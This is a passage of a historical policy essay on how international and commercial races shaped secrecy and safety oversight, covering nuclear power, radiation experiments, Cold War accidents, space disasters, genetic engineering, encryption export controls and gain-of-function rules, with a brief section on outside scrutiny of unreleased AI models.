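Brooks had warned in 1956 that, without a prototype, details that seemed trivial could cause serious surprises, and a loose piece of metal was such a surprise. But the AEC's staff had argued that the containment would protect the public even if fuel melted, and nobody outside the plant was harmed. The accident was too small to show whether the containment could have withstood the worst accidents that worried the panel.

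### How much the race explains

Fear of falling behind other countries best explains the hurry. The United States could have waited years for nuclear electricity, and without foreign competitors it would have had little reason to approve a breeder near two cities before testing the larger one in Idaho.

The international race to develop nuclear power does not explain why the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied on private companies. Gore and Holifield wanted to win the race with government reactors, which would have removed the need to please investors but left the AEC inspecting its own plants. Under Strauss's policy, the AEC depended on utilities that had little prospect of profit and could easily withdraw, so it had a reason to keep its rules lenient. Congress's Joint Committee gave it another by repeatedly threatening to make it build reactors itself if the companies were too slow.

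The dispute over public and private power also explains much of the scrutiny that the Detroit reactor received. The AEC had granted two earlier permits without uproar, although both were for water-cooled reactors, which experts understood better. A union official saw the Detroit permit as a chance to show that Strauss would relax safety rules "simply to prove his ideological point" about private enterprise. Strauss called the opposition part of an attack on free enterprise. If the two parties had agreed about who should build reactors, fewer people would have had a motive to publicise the panel's doubts.

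When experts disagreed about a reactor's safety, officials could choose the view that suited their schedule. They are unlikely to have approved a reactor that every expert considered dangerous, since a disaster would have set their programme back by years. In Mazuzan and Walker's account of the August vote, the clearest sign that haste affected a safety decision is Vance's remark about delay, which referred to the programme, not to the Soviet Union. The race's influence on the permit was probably indirect. It had helped make rapid development national policy in 1954, and the commissioners were carrying out that policy two years later.

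### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The nuclear industry grew quickly in the 1960s for largely commercial reasons. General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at a loss to create a market, and utilities saw nuclear power as a way to avoid the cost of cleaning up coal plants. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about one year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly.

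The new reactors were also much larger, and AEC experts realised that a melted core might break through the containment. Public safety now depended on barely tested emergency systems that would flood an overheating core with water. The AEC nevertheless moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to developing fast breeders. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called a working breeder "a priority national goal" because it promised almost unlimited energy.

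In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the result did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the Joint Committee, partly because Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The AEC was again withholding safety doubts to protect a favoured project, as it had in 1956, although rivalry with the Soviet Union was now a much smaller part of its reasons. An agency given the job of promoting a technology during a race may continue to put promotion first after the race becomes less urgent.

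By then the AEC had more critics. The controversy over fallout from weapons tests had made people more anxious about radiation, and environmental groups objected to the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers and lakes. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg that summer, accepted the ruling and told nuclear executives not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Hearings on emergency cooling then took up 135 days and revealed disagreements among the AEC's own experts.

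Critics argued that one agency could not both promote nuclear power and police it, while the industry wanted faster licences. After Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably license them faster. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving research and development to the Energy Research and Development Administration and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in January 1975. Regulators no longer answered to commissioners who also had to promote reactors. Anderson had considered the same reform in 1956, but Congress adopted it only when people who wanted more reactors also had a reason to support it.

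## Secrecy, accidents and the return of outside scrutiny

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) withheld its experts' doubts about the Detroit reactor in 1956, and in 1971 it tried to hide a disappointing test of emergency cooling. Neither disclosure would have helped the Soviet Union build a bomb. But the AEC had spent its early years under a 1946 law that, as Walker and Wellock note, stressed the need for secrecy.

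Rivalry gives officials a good reason to keep some facts about a technology from other countries. Classifying those facts also hides them from nearby residents, workers, doctors and most legislators, who might object to a hazard if they knew about it. The people running the programme then hear less criticism, and their mistakes can last for years, until an accident or a disclosure allows outsiders to scrutinise the programme again.

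### Oversight after the fact

Elections do little to correct this on their own. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* argues that neither voters nor a government's political opponents can judge its performance without the relevant information. Many people also don't want that information. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, writes that politicians and citizens in all democracies tend to leave covert operations to the few people who know about them, some of whom regret having to carry the responsibility.

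Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, argued that some democracies can keep secrets from a rival and still answer for them later. This retrospective oversight, as he called it, depends on freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislators with the power to investigate, and a free press. Officials can hide a weapon's design today, but they know that a critic may one day read how they ran the programme, which gives citizens some reason to trust them in the meantime.

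*Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis* reports that Colaresi later found that countries with retrospective oversight spent more on their armed forces, had more support for military action and did better in international crises. This suggests that accountability need not weaken a country against its rivals, though countries with good information laws may have other advantages. None of these outcomes measures safety. An inquiry thirty years later also comes too late for anyone the programme harmed, and it will find little if nobody kept the records.

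### Radiation experiments in the United States

Between 1944 and 1974 the American government sponsored nearly 4,000 experiments that exposed people to radiation. It also deliberately released radiation into the environment several hundred times. These figures come from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*. President Clinton appointed the committee's fourteen members, all private citizens, in January 1994 and ordered federal agencies to give them any relevant document, secret or not.

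Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive material to trace processes in the body, and probably did no physical harm. But some gave children doses that raised their risk of thyroid cancer by more than doctors would now accept, and in several studies patients died soon after receiving much larger doses. In the 1940s and 1950s doctors commonly experimented on patients without telling them. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected 18 people with plutonium. The results guided safety procedures for plutonium, but the public could not see the report until 1971, according to the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*.

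National security was only one reason for the secrecy. In a 1947 memo quoted in the Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994), the AEC told staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". That year the AEC's medical advisers also secretly made informed consent a condition for declassifying an experiment. The condition should have protected patients, but according to the committee's full *ACHRE Report*, the AEC apparently relied on it to keep secret some experiments in which doctors had not asked for consent.

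The government also wanted to know how much fallout from nuclear tests people had absorbed. In the early 1950s, researchers collected human tissue to find out, and used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn infants. The committee found written evidence that officials were worried about public relations, but had more trouble finding a national security reason for the secrecy. In 1995, surviving participants found it hard to reconstruct one.

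Secrecy harmed democratic accountability more than it harmed the physical safety of most subjects. The committee concluded that researchers had been fairly successful at keeping the risks of their experiments low, even without outside critics.

Conditions in the uranium mines were far worse. The government studied the men who mined uranium for weapons as they breathed radon at levels well above those known to be dangerous. It did not require ventilation that would have reduced the danger, and it did not adequately warn the miners, who might have demanded ventilation if they had known the risk. At least several hundred of them died of lung cancer.

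In 1993, after the Cold War, the Clinton administration began reviewing government secrecy. That November Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, learned that an Albuquerque newspaper was about to publish an investigation of the plutonium injections, and her department added human experiments to the topics it would disclose. This was retrospective oversight of the kind Colaresi describes, but much of the evidence was gone. For most experiments the committee found only fragments of data, usually without the subjects' names, and some potentially important collections had disappeared. In late 1993 Congress's auditors had reported 13 secret releases of radiation, and a wider search later found hundreds. The committee also warned that the government could still conduct secret research on people.

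### Mayak and Sverdlovsk

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals, which made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. *The Kyshtym Explosion*, by the historian Kate Brown, describes how workers lived in a closed city and had sworn to keep the plant's secrets. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people from a contaminated area that included a strip about 105 kilometres long. They did not admit to the explosion until June 1989. The official reason for the silence was that the plant was military, according to *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* in the Los Angeles Times.

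Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, writes that by 1960 the CIA had a clear picture of the Soviet accident from informants and aerial photographs. Rabl says that American officials kept quiet about their rival's accident to protect the image of their own nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium plant.

Zhores Medvedev, a former Soviet biochemist, described the accident at Mayak in a British magazine in November 1976, according to a 1977 news report, *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* (Papers Past). American government laboratories then played down his account. From 1960 onwards, secrecy about Mayak kept far more from people who lived near nuclear plants in the Soviet Union and the United States than it did from the enemy.

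In April and May 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* traces the outbreak to a military plant that produced anthrax. Someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

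This time the Americans did accuse their rival. In early 1980 the Carter administration blamed the outbreak on a biological agent, and the Reagan administration later cited it as its main evidence that Moscow was violating the treaty against germ weapons. But some American allies and independent experts thought the evidence was thin, and the accusation was easier to doubt because the United States stood to gain from it. The Soviet explanation was also plausible, since contaminated feed does sometimes spread anthrax among animals.

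Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, confirmed in May 1992 that military research had caused the outbreak, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). The biologist Matthew Meselson led independent investigations in the city in 1992 and 1993. His team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching south from the military site, the direction the wind had blown shortly before the outbreak, according to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*.

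Yeltsin headed the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk in 1979. He said he had complained to the head of the KGB, who told the defence minister to shut down the laboratories, but that the military moved them to another region and continued the work. Yeltsin had an interest in making himself look good, but if his account is true, even a powerful official who knew about the accident could not stop the programme by complaining in private.

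| Concealed events | Official disclosure | Delay | What ended the concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American radiation experiments and releases, 1944–74 | 1993–95 | About 20 to 50 years | A review of Cold War secrecy, a newspaper investigation and a presidential committee |
| Mayak explosion, 1957 | 1989 | 32 years | Medvedev's article abroad, and much later an official admission |
| Sverdlovsk outbreak, 1979 | 1992 | 13 years | Yeltsin's admission, followed by independent investigations |

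The United States was not clearly faster than the Soviet Union to admit what it had done, although some information about its experiments came out earlier. Its advantage was that outsiders could read secret files and question witnesses once it decided to investigate. All three official disclosures came as the Cold War was ending or afterwards. This timing is consistent with the idea that rivalry helped to sustain the secrecy, but the Soviet Union's growing openness and subsequent collapse would have brought out many secrets anyway.

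### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The American and Soviet governments wanted the world to watch their race to the Moon, so they could not easily hide the deaths of a crew. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the American astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their cabin was full of pure oxygen, in which fire spreads very quickly, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA, the American space agency, had not classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical teams were standing by.

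NASA appointed a review board the same day. Six of its eight members, including the chairman, worked for NASA, and critics complained that the agency was investigating itself, as Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* recounts. The board still concluded that the Apollo team had neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety".

The Senate also held hearings. Clinton Anderson, who had made the AEC publish its experts' reports a decade earlier, now chaired the Senate's space committee. Another member, Walter Mondale, asked about a 1965 report in which a NASA team under General Samuel Phillips had severely criticised North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft. NASA had not told Congress about the report, and its officials first said they knew of no such document. The committee eventually obtained it from an unofficial source.

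NASA testified that the problems in the Phillips report had not led to the fire. But in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy worried that without the fire, serious failings in the programme "might never have come to light".

Congress created a permanent safety panel to advise NASA on its hazards and standards. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* describes the panel as the first independent body in the agency's history to review safety continuously. The panel can only advise. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, Congress required it to report every year to legislators as well as to NASA.

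After the fire, NASA set up safety offices separate from flight management, replaced the hatch and strictly limited combustible material in the cabin. The first crewed flight slipped from February 1967 to October 1968. The Senate committee did not fault NASA for delaying it, although it regretted that the United States might miss its target of a Moon landing by the end of 1969. The race may have contributed to the fire by making managers hurry, but the senators mainly blamed overconfidence after years of success with pure oxygen.

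Soyuz 1 crashed on 24 April 1967, killing Vladimir Komarov, the only cosmonaut aboard, because its main parachute had stuck in its container. The design bureau had launched him before completing a fully successful automated flight, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*. At least three senior people had objected to the launch and lost the vote, though none of them had foreseen the parachute failure. The Soviet Union had not put anyone in space for just over two years, and its leaders wanted a spectacular flight for May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution.

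According to Time's *Death of a Cosmonaut*, the Soviet press agency announced Komarov's death and blamed twisted parachute straps. A government commission then investigated in private. Its director, Dmitry Ustinov, also led the space programme for the Communist Party, and The Space Review counts him among those responsible for the accident.

The commission ordered sensible changes, such as a larger parachute container with polished walls. The parachute system's chief designer lost his job, though some engineers privately suspected a mistake at the spacecraft factory, which would have cleared him. The Soviet public did not learn crucial details of the flight until a newspaper published them in June 1989, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Investigation into the Soyuz-1 accident*.

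Both countries fixed their spacecraft, which they needed to do to stay in the race. Only American legislators discovered what managers had known beforehand and created a lasting outside reviewer. The race alone cannot explain this difference, since both countries were in it. The likeliest explanation is that Congress and the American press could ask questions that nobody in the Soviet Union could ask publicly, though two accidents are a small basis for comparison.

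### The end of airborne nuclear alert

From 1961 the US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air at all times, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) describes five crashes of these bombers, including three in the United States (two in early 1961 and one in January 1964). The Air Force strengthened the aircraft after the first crash and continued the flights.

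On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares. Three hydrogen bombs fell on land, where some were damaged and released plutonium. A fourth lay in the Mediterranean for 80 days. American policy was to neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons abroad, so press officers discussed the search without acknowledging that it was for a bomb.

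On 21 January 1968 another B-52 caught fire near Thule in Greenland because the crew had put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice, and its four bombs broke up and scattered plutonium. The airborne alert ended the next day.

The Thule crash had such a quick effect partly because senior Defense Department officials already wanted to end the flights. They had been trying to do so for several years, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013). The United States also had more long-range missiles and better early warning than in 1961, so it could give up the flights at less risk.

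Foreign governments also restricted what the Air Force could do. Spain refused to let nuclear-armed flights over its territory resume, and Denmark, which governed Greenland, insisted that the United States consult it before flying or storing nuclear weapons there. Both governments had influence because the United States needed access to their territory, while Americans who lived near the earlier crashes had no such power.

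Ending the flights had removed the hazard that the public could see, and dangers in the weapons themselves attracted less attention. In the mid-1970s researchers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, identified four nuclear weapons systems that needed urgent review because of concerns about accidental nuclear explosions. According to a 1986 history of weapons safety quoted by the National Security Archive, the need to keep weapons ready for combat prevented officials from taking every possible safety measure.

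### When an accident strengthens oversight

An accident is more likely to bring in outsiders if they can see it. Soviet officials could hide an explosion at a closed city, but the United States could not hide its search for a hydrogen bomb off the Spanish coast near Palomares. Slow harm is easy to miss even in a more open country. The uranium miners died one at a time over many years, so there was no single event to investigate. Visibility is not enough, though, since the bombers kept flying for two years after the Palomares accident.

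An independent investigator seems to matter less for finding the broken part than for finding out who ignored a warning. NASA's employees and the Soviet commission both had strong reasons to prevent another accident but less reason to expose their superiors, and in the American case it was senators who pursued the Phillips report. The radiation committee was more independent than either and could read secret files, but it started work decades late and could only recommend changes.

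Even a legislature with a right to information may not know what to ask for. The AEC was legally required to keep its congressional committee fully informed, but it still tried to withhold the cooling results. Mondale knew about the Phillips report only because someone had talked. Formal access therefore works best when people inside the programme are willing to speak, and strict security control is most likely to silence those people.

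### Unreleased AI models

An AI developer can use a new model inside the company before releasing it, and during that time outsiders depend largely on what the company tells them. Neighbours and journalists might not notice a dangerous failure there, because it could be invisible like the radon in the uranium mines, rather than obvious like the wreckage at Palomares.

Governments can reduce this problem by testing models before release, but they may not publish what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies to give it access voluntarily, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Governments also have good reason to withhold some results, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might be useful to a foreign government or a terrorist. The AEC's files show how easily officials can use such reasons to withhold information that would only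 bring bad publicity. The auditors promised under the White House accord could provide an outside check, but an auditor whom a company chooses and pays is less independent than NASA's safety panel, which reports to Congress.

Oversight after the fact is also harder to apply to private companies. Freedom of information laws mostly cover government records, and the American law exempts trade secrets even when an agency holds them. A future inquiry into an AI accident would therefore depend on whether the law had required developers to record their internal tests and failures and keep those records available to investigators.

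## Genetic engineering, encryption and dangerous pathogens

Much of the early work on genetic engineering and modern encryption took place in universities and private companies, so the American government could not easily keep it secret. Officials therefore had to consider where scientists and firms might move and what foreign firms might sell, as well as what an enemy might learn. Research on dangerous pathogens (organisms that cause disease) depended more on federal money, which gave officials more control over it.

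### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments with this recombinant DNA. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume them.

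They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and biological containment meant using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments seemed too dangerous to do. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that included many of these principles, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts.

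The NIH guidelines bound only scientists who depended on federal money, since the main penalty was losing it. On the day NIH issued them, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised debate on whether to ban the research altogether, including at Harvard and MIT. An eight-member citizens' board studied the matter during a moratorium on the more hazardous experiments. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Democratic accountability had grown, because people with no stake in the research had examined it and set conditions.

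Bills in Congress in 1977 and 1978 would have extended the rules to every laboratory, including company laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission to run the system, while others preferred to leave it with the health department. Legislators also disagreed about whether federal law should preempt stricter local rules. Many scientists lobbied against the bills. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the bills' failure to these divisions. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, was relieved, because he feared both differing local restrictions and an inflexible national law. He soon revised the guidelines, which he could do without asking Congress.

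### Why the rules on genetic engineering loosened

NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in January 1980, and by the early 1980s few of the original restrictions remained. The historian Susan Wright explained the change in *Molecular Politics* (1994), a study of American and British policy based on interviews and archives. Her 1990s essay *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, later published online (Wright 2016), argued that "the exertion of social interests" settled the issue, not the solution of technical problems. These interests included governments and multinational companies that hoped to profit from biotechnology.

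The comparison with Britain is the most persuasive part of the argument. Britain's advisory group on genetic manipulation included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. After 1978, concern about international competitiveness overcame the unions' reservations, and the two policies became similar again. Competitiveness would have mattered less in the British debate if the unions had changed their minds only because of new safety data.

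Some American biologists complained that colleagues in countries with looser rules were getting ahead. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to clone the human insulin gene flew to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England, because it had no access to a suitable one at home. Its Californian rival, Genentech, won the race after building the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not cover.

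The competing explanation is that estimates of the risk fell. In June 1977, specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that *E. coli* K-12, the weakened bacterium used in most of these experiments, could not realistically cause an epidemic. According to Xconomy, NIH relaxed its rules "as laboratory experience accumulated and dangers of genetic engineering failed to materialize".

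Wright disputed that the science had settled the matter. In a 1986 article she used the transcript of an earlier scientific meeting to argue that experts had concentrated on whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and had given less attention to laboratory workers and other organisms. This is a good objection to how broadly NIH relaxed its rules. The evidence for K-12 was strong, but the changes also covered organisms that scientists had studied less. NIH also allowed companies to exceed its original ten-litre limit on cultures, which had made factory production impossible.

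The records Wright cites show that industry had access to the people making these decisions. NIH's director met companies on 2 June 1976, three weeks before the guidelines came out, and drug manufacturers met health officials in 1978 and 1979. A Confederation of British Industry paper on large-scale production reached NIH's files in 1981, so American officials could see what industry in a competing country wanted. These records don't prove that officials acted on what they heard or read. Several industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, which could have been a race to the bottom or a response to the same research.

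Reassuring evidence and competition probably explain different parts of the decision. Without the evidence, officials would have struggled to loosen the rules at all, especially with Congress and local councils watching. Competition better explains why they extended the looser rules beyond the organism they knew best, and why they did so when the first commercial products were within reach. No known disaster has occurred since then, which supports their decision, but they could not have known that in 1980.

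Public-safety oversight therefore rose sharply in 1976 and fell within about five years. Security control played little part. Democratic accountability increased as the rules weakened. The 1978 revision reserved at least a fifth of the seats on each local safety committee for outsiders and added more members of the public to NIH's own advisory committee.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted other countries to keep using codes it could break. American law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to export it.

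This arrangement worked while governments did most of the research. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The following summer an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main engineers' association that presenting such work at international meetings might break arms export law. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyers and presented two of his students' papers himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on inventions by a Wisconsin professor and a Seattle engineer, but withdrew them after protests.

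That year, the Justice Department advised that requiring licences for scientific papers on cryptography would be unconstitutional. This legal limit on security control did not depend on how serious the Soviet threat was. The NSA then settled for an arrangement in which researchers could voluntarily send it their papers before publication.

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device that would strongly encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, split into two halves that two federal agencies would store. During a call, the chip also sent the key for that conversation in encrypted form. Police with legal authority to listen could collect both halves, reconstruct the chip's key and use it to decrypt the conversation's key.

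The administration mainly presented the chip as a way to help police tap the phones of criminals and terrorists, so foreign rivalry was only part of the motive. But the NSA had designed the encryption method and kept it classified, so outsiders could not test it properly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could replace the coded field with a false one. The receiving chip checked the field with a code of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try false fields until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the police could not use the false field to decrypt it.

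Use of the chip was voluntary, and it sold badly. Foreign customers in particular had little reason to buy a telephone that the American government could tap.

### How the export limits came undone

The government limited encryption exports mainly by key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one.

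| Rule in force from | Longest key in ordinary exported software | Possible keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion |
| End of 1996 | 56 bits, if the company promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys | About 72 quadrillion |
| End of 1998 | 56 bits, without that promise | About 72 quadrillion |
| January 2000 | Any length, after one technical review | No fixed number |

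By the mid-1990s the export limits were hard to defend on technical grounds. In 1995 a French researcher broke the 40-bit encryption in the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using idle time on other people's computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. American software companies had to sell weak products abroad or maintain separate versions, and customers knew which version they were getting.

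Washington's limits did not apply to foreign companies. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. The count showed that a determined buyer could get strong encryption from a foreign supplier, but it did not measure how many sales American companies had lost.

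Foreign competitors undermined both the commercial and the security arguments for the export controls, because such a control protects nobody if the customer can buy the same thing elsewhere. Safety regulation doesn't have this weakness, since a rule that makes a laboratory safer protects its neighbours even if no other country adopts it.

Other pressures also favoured looser limits on encryption exports. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended relaxing the limits step by step after most of its committee had seen classified evidence. More than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to remove most of them. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who argued that publishing encryption software was protected speech, although the court later agreed to reconsider. That September the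 administration announced that it would relax the limits. The new rules, which took effect in January 2000, still restricted sales to countries under embargo.

The evidence that commercial rivalry had an effect is stronger for encryption than for genetic engineering, because the encryption rule concerned exports and companies complained openly about foreign competitors. But court cases and faster computers would have strained the limits anyway. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by then, which made the old security argument less urgent but did not eliminate it.

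Security control weakened. Whether public safety gained or lost is disputed, since strong encryption protects people's bank accounts but also hides some crimes from the police. Democratic accountability gained from the public fight, because judges and independent researchers could test the government's arguments. Some of that gain disappeared when the NSA, having lost the public argument, pursued the same aim in secret, where few people could object. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme costing about $250 million a year that included covert efforts to make commercial encryption easier for the agency to break.

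### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Officials already knew from Sverdlovsk that a rival state had produced anthrax for military use, and many people at first suspected foreign involvement in the letters.

Congress responded by tightening access to the especially dangerous organisms and toxins listed as select agents. Before 2001, a laboratory had to register only if it sent or received them. Under laws passed in 2001 and 2002, it had to register if it possessed them, and the FBI had to screen everyone with access. The 2001 law also denied access to most citizens of countries that the State Department listed as sponsors of terrorism.

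The government also spent far more on research into vaccines and treatments, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) describes. This research was a response to fear of dangerous pathogens, but it required people to handle them in high-containment laboratories, so the United States built many more of these laboratories. They have filtered air, controlled entry and, at the highest level, full-body suits with their own air supply.

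The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) that nobody knew how many such laboratories the United States had. The number registered to handle select agents at the second-highest safety level had risen from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, but laboratories working only on dangerous organisms not listed as select agents did not have to register. No agency was responsible for tracking the expansion or judging the combined risk, and GAO recommended that the government assign one body to review both.

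The gap mattered because each new laboratory adds staff who can make mistakes. Texas A&M University failed to report several accidents, including a worker's infection, and paid a $1 million fine. The infection became known after an activist group requested the university's records. GAO also examined the case of Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the letters. He died before any trial, but if the FBI was right, the danger that prompted the expansion came from inside an American biodefence laboratory.

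Some scientists thought they already had too many inspectors. "We are oversighted enough", the virologist Peter Palese told The Scientist. The complaint was reasonable, since laboratories with select agents did face more paperwork after 2001, but GAO was concerned with the system as a whole rather than individual laboratories. Five years later GAO was still calling for a national strategy. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that each agency had expanded to suit its own mission and budget. That July the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had stopped shipping its most hazardous materials after possible exposures to anthrax and an accident involving bird flu.

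Security control rose most after 2001. Public-safety oversight also rose in the registered laboratories, but it did not keep up with the number of laboratories. International rivalry played only a limited part. Legislators mainly feared terrorism, although the nationality ban shows that they were also thinking about hostile states. The episode supports the prediction that an external threat enlarges the state's powers, but gives much less support to the hope that those powers will protect people from accidents.

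### The 2025 order on risky biological research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists sometimes do it to learn how a natural outbreak might develop. In 2011, two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, and American officials then wrote several rounds of rules for such work. The latest rules, from 2024, were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

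The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to stop funding such research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern (e.g., China)". It accused the Biden administration of allowing the research with too little oversight and of paying for work in China, and cited COVID-19 as a warning. Officials were to do this while keeping the United States the world leader in biotechnology.

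Rivalry with China therefore appeared in an order that tightened safety rules, although the race models would predict looser ones. Part of the reason is that people who distrust a rival's laboratories also worry about accidents there. Another part is domestic politics, since many Republicans believed that the pandemic had started in a Chinese laboratory with some American funding. This gave them a reason to restrict the research, one that had little to do with winning a technological contest. The order's text doesn't show which mattered more.

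Officials had 120 days to write the new policy and took more than fourteen months. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued it, banning federal money for experiments that would produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible, if the result could seriously harm society. Earlier rules had relied partly on lists of organisms, whereas this one covers any biological agent. It works in several steps:

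- Scientists must state in writing whether a proposed project might produce one of the seven outcomes.
- If it might, they and a committee at their institution assess the risks and explain how they will change the experiment to avoid them.
- A single review body outside the funding agency then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
- The same body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declared harmless.

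An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. On paper, the rules greatly increase public-safety oversight and make it more independent than when funding agencies reviewed their own projects. The review body must publish a yearly report, which helps accountability, but the report may leave out anything that could compromise national security. Agencies can also ask for a 30-day review of work that is "critical to national security". This shortens the review of projects in which the government has the greatest interest, though the ban still applies to them.

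The American Society for Microbiology says the categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The early suspensions give some support to this objection. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that they covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If the objection is right, a policy meant to protect Americans from dangerous research could also make them more dependent on other countries' science.

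Much of the system was still unfinished in November 2026. One part of the policy required funding agencies to publish their guidance by 17 November, but another gave them until January. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed that month that NIH was keeping the suspended research on hold until it had set its own requirements. NIH had by then told scientists that from July 2027 they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow national screening rules. It was also considering comments on a draft, described in its *Request for Comment* (2026), that would replace the guidelines descended from those of 1976 and cover all biological hazards.

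The funding ban does not apply to companies that take no federal money. According to the policy, stopping dangerous gain-of-function research throughout the United States would require a new law. Congress has not passed one, nor did it pass the 1977 and 1978 bills that would have covered private laboratories.

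## Competition between AI companies and their own safety rules

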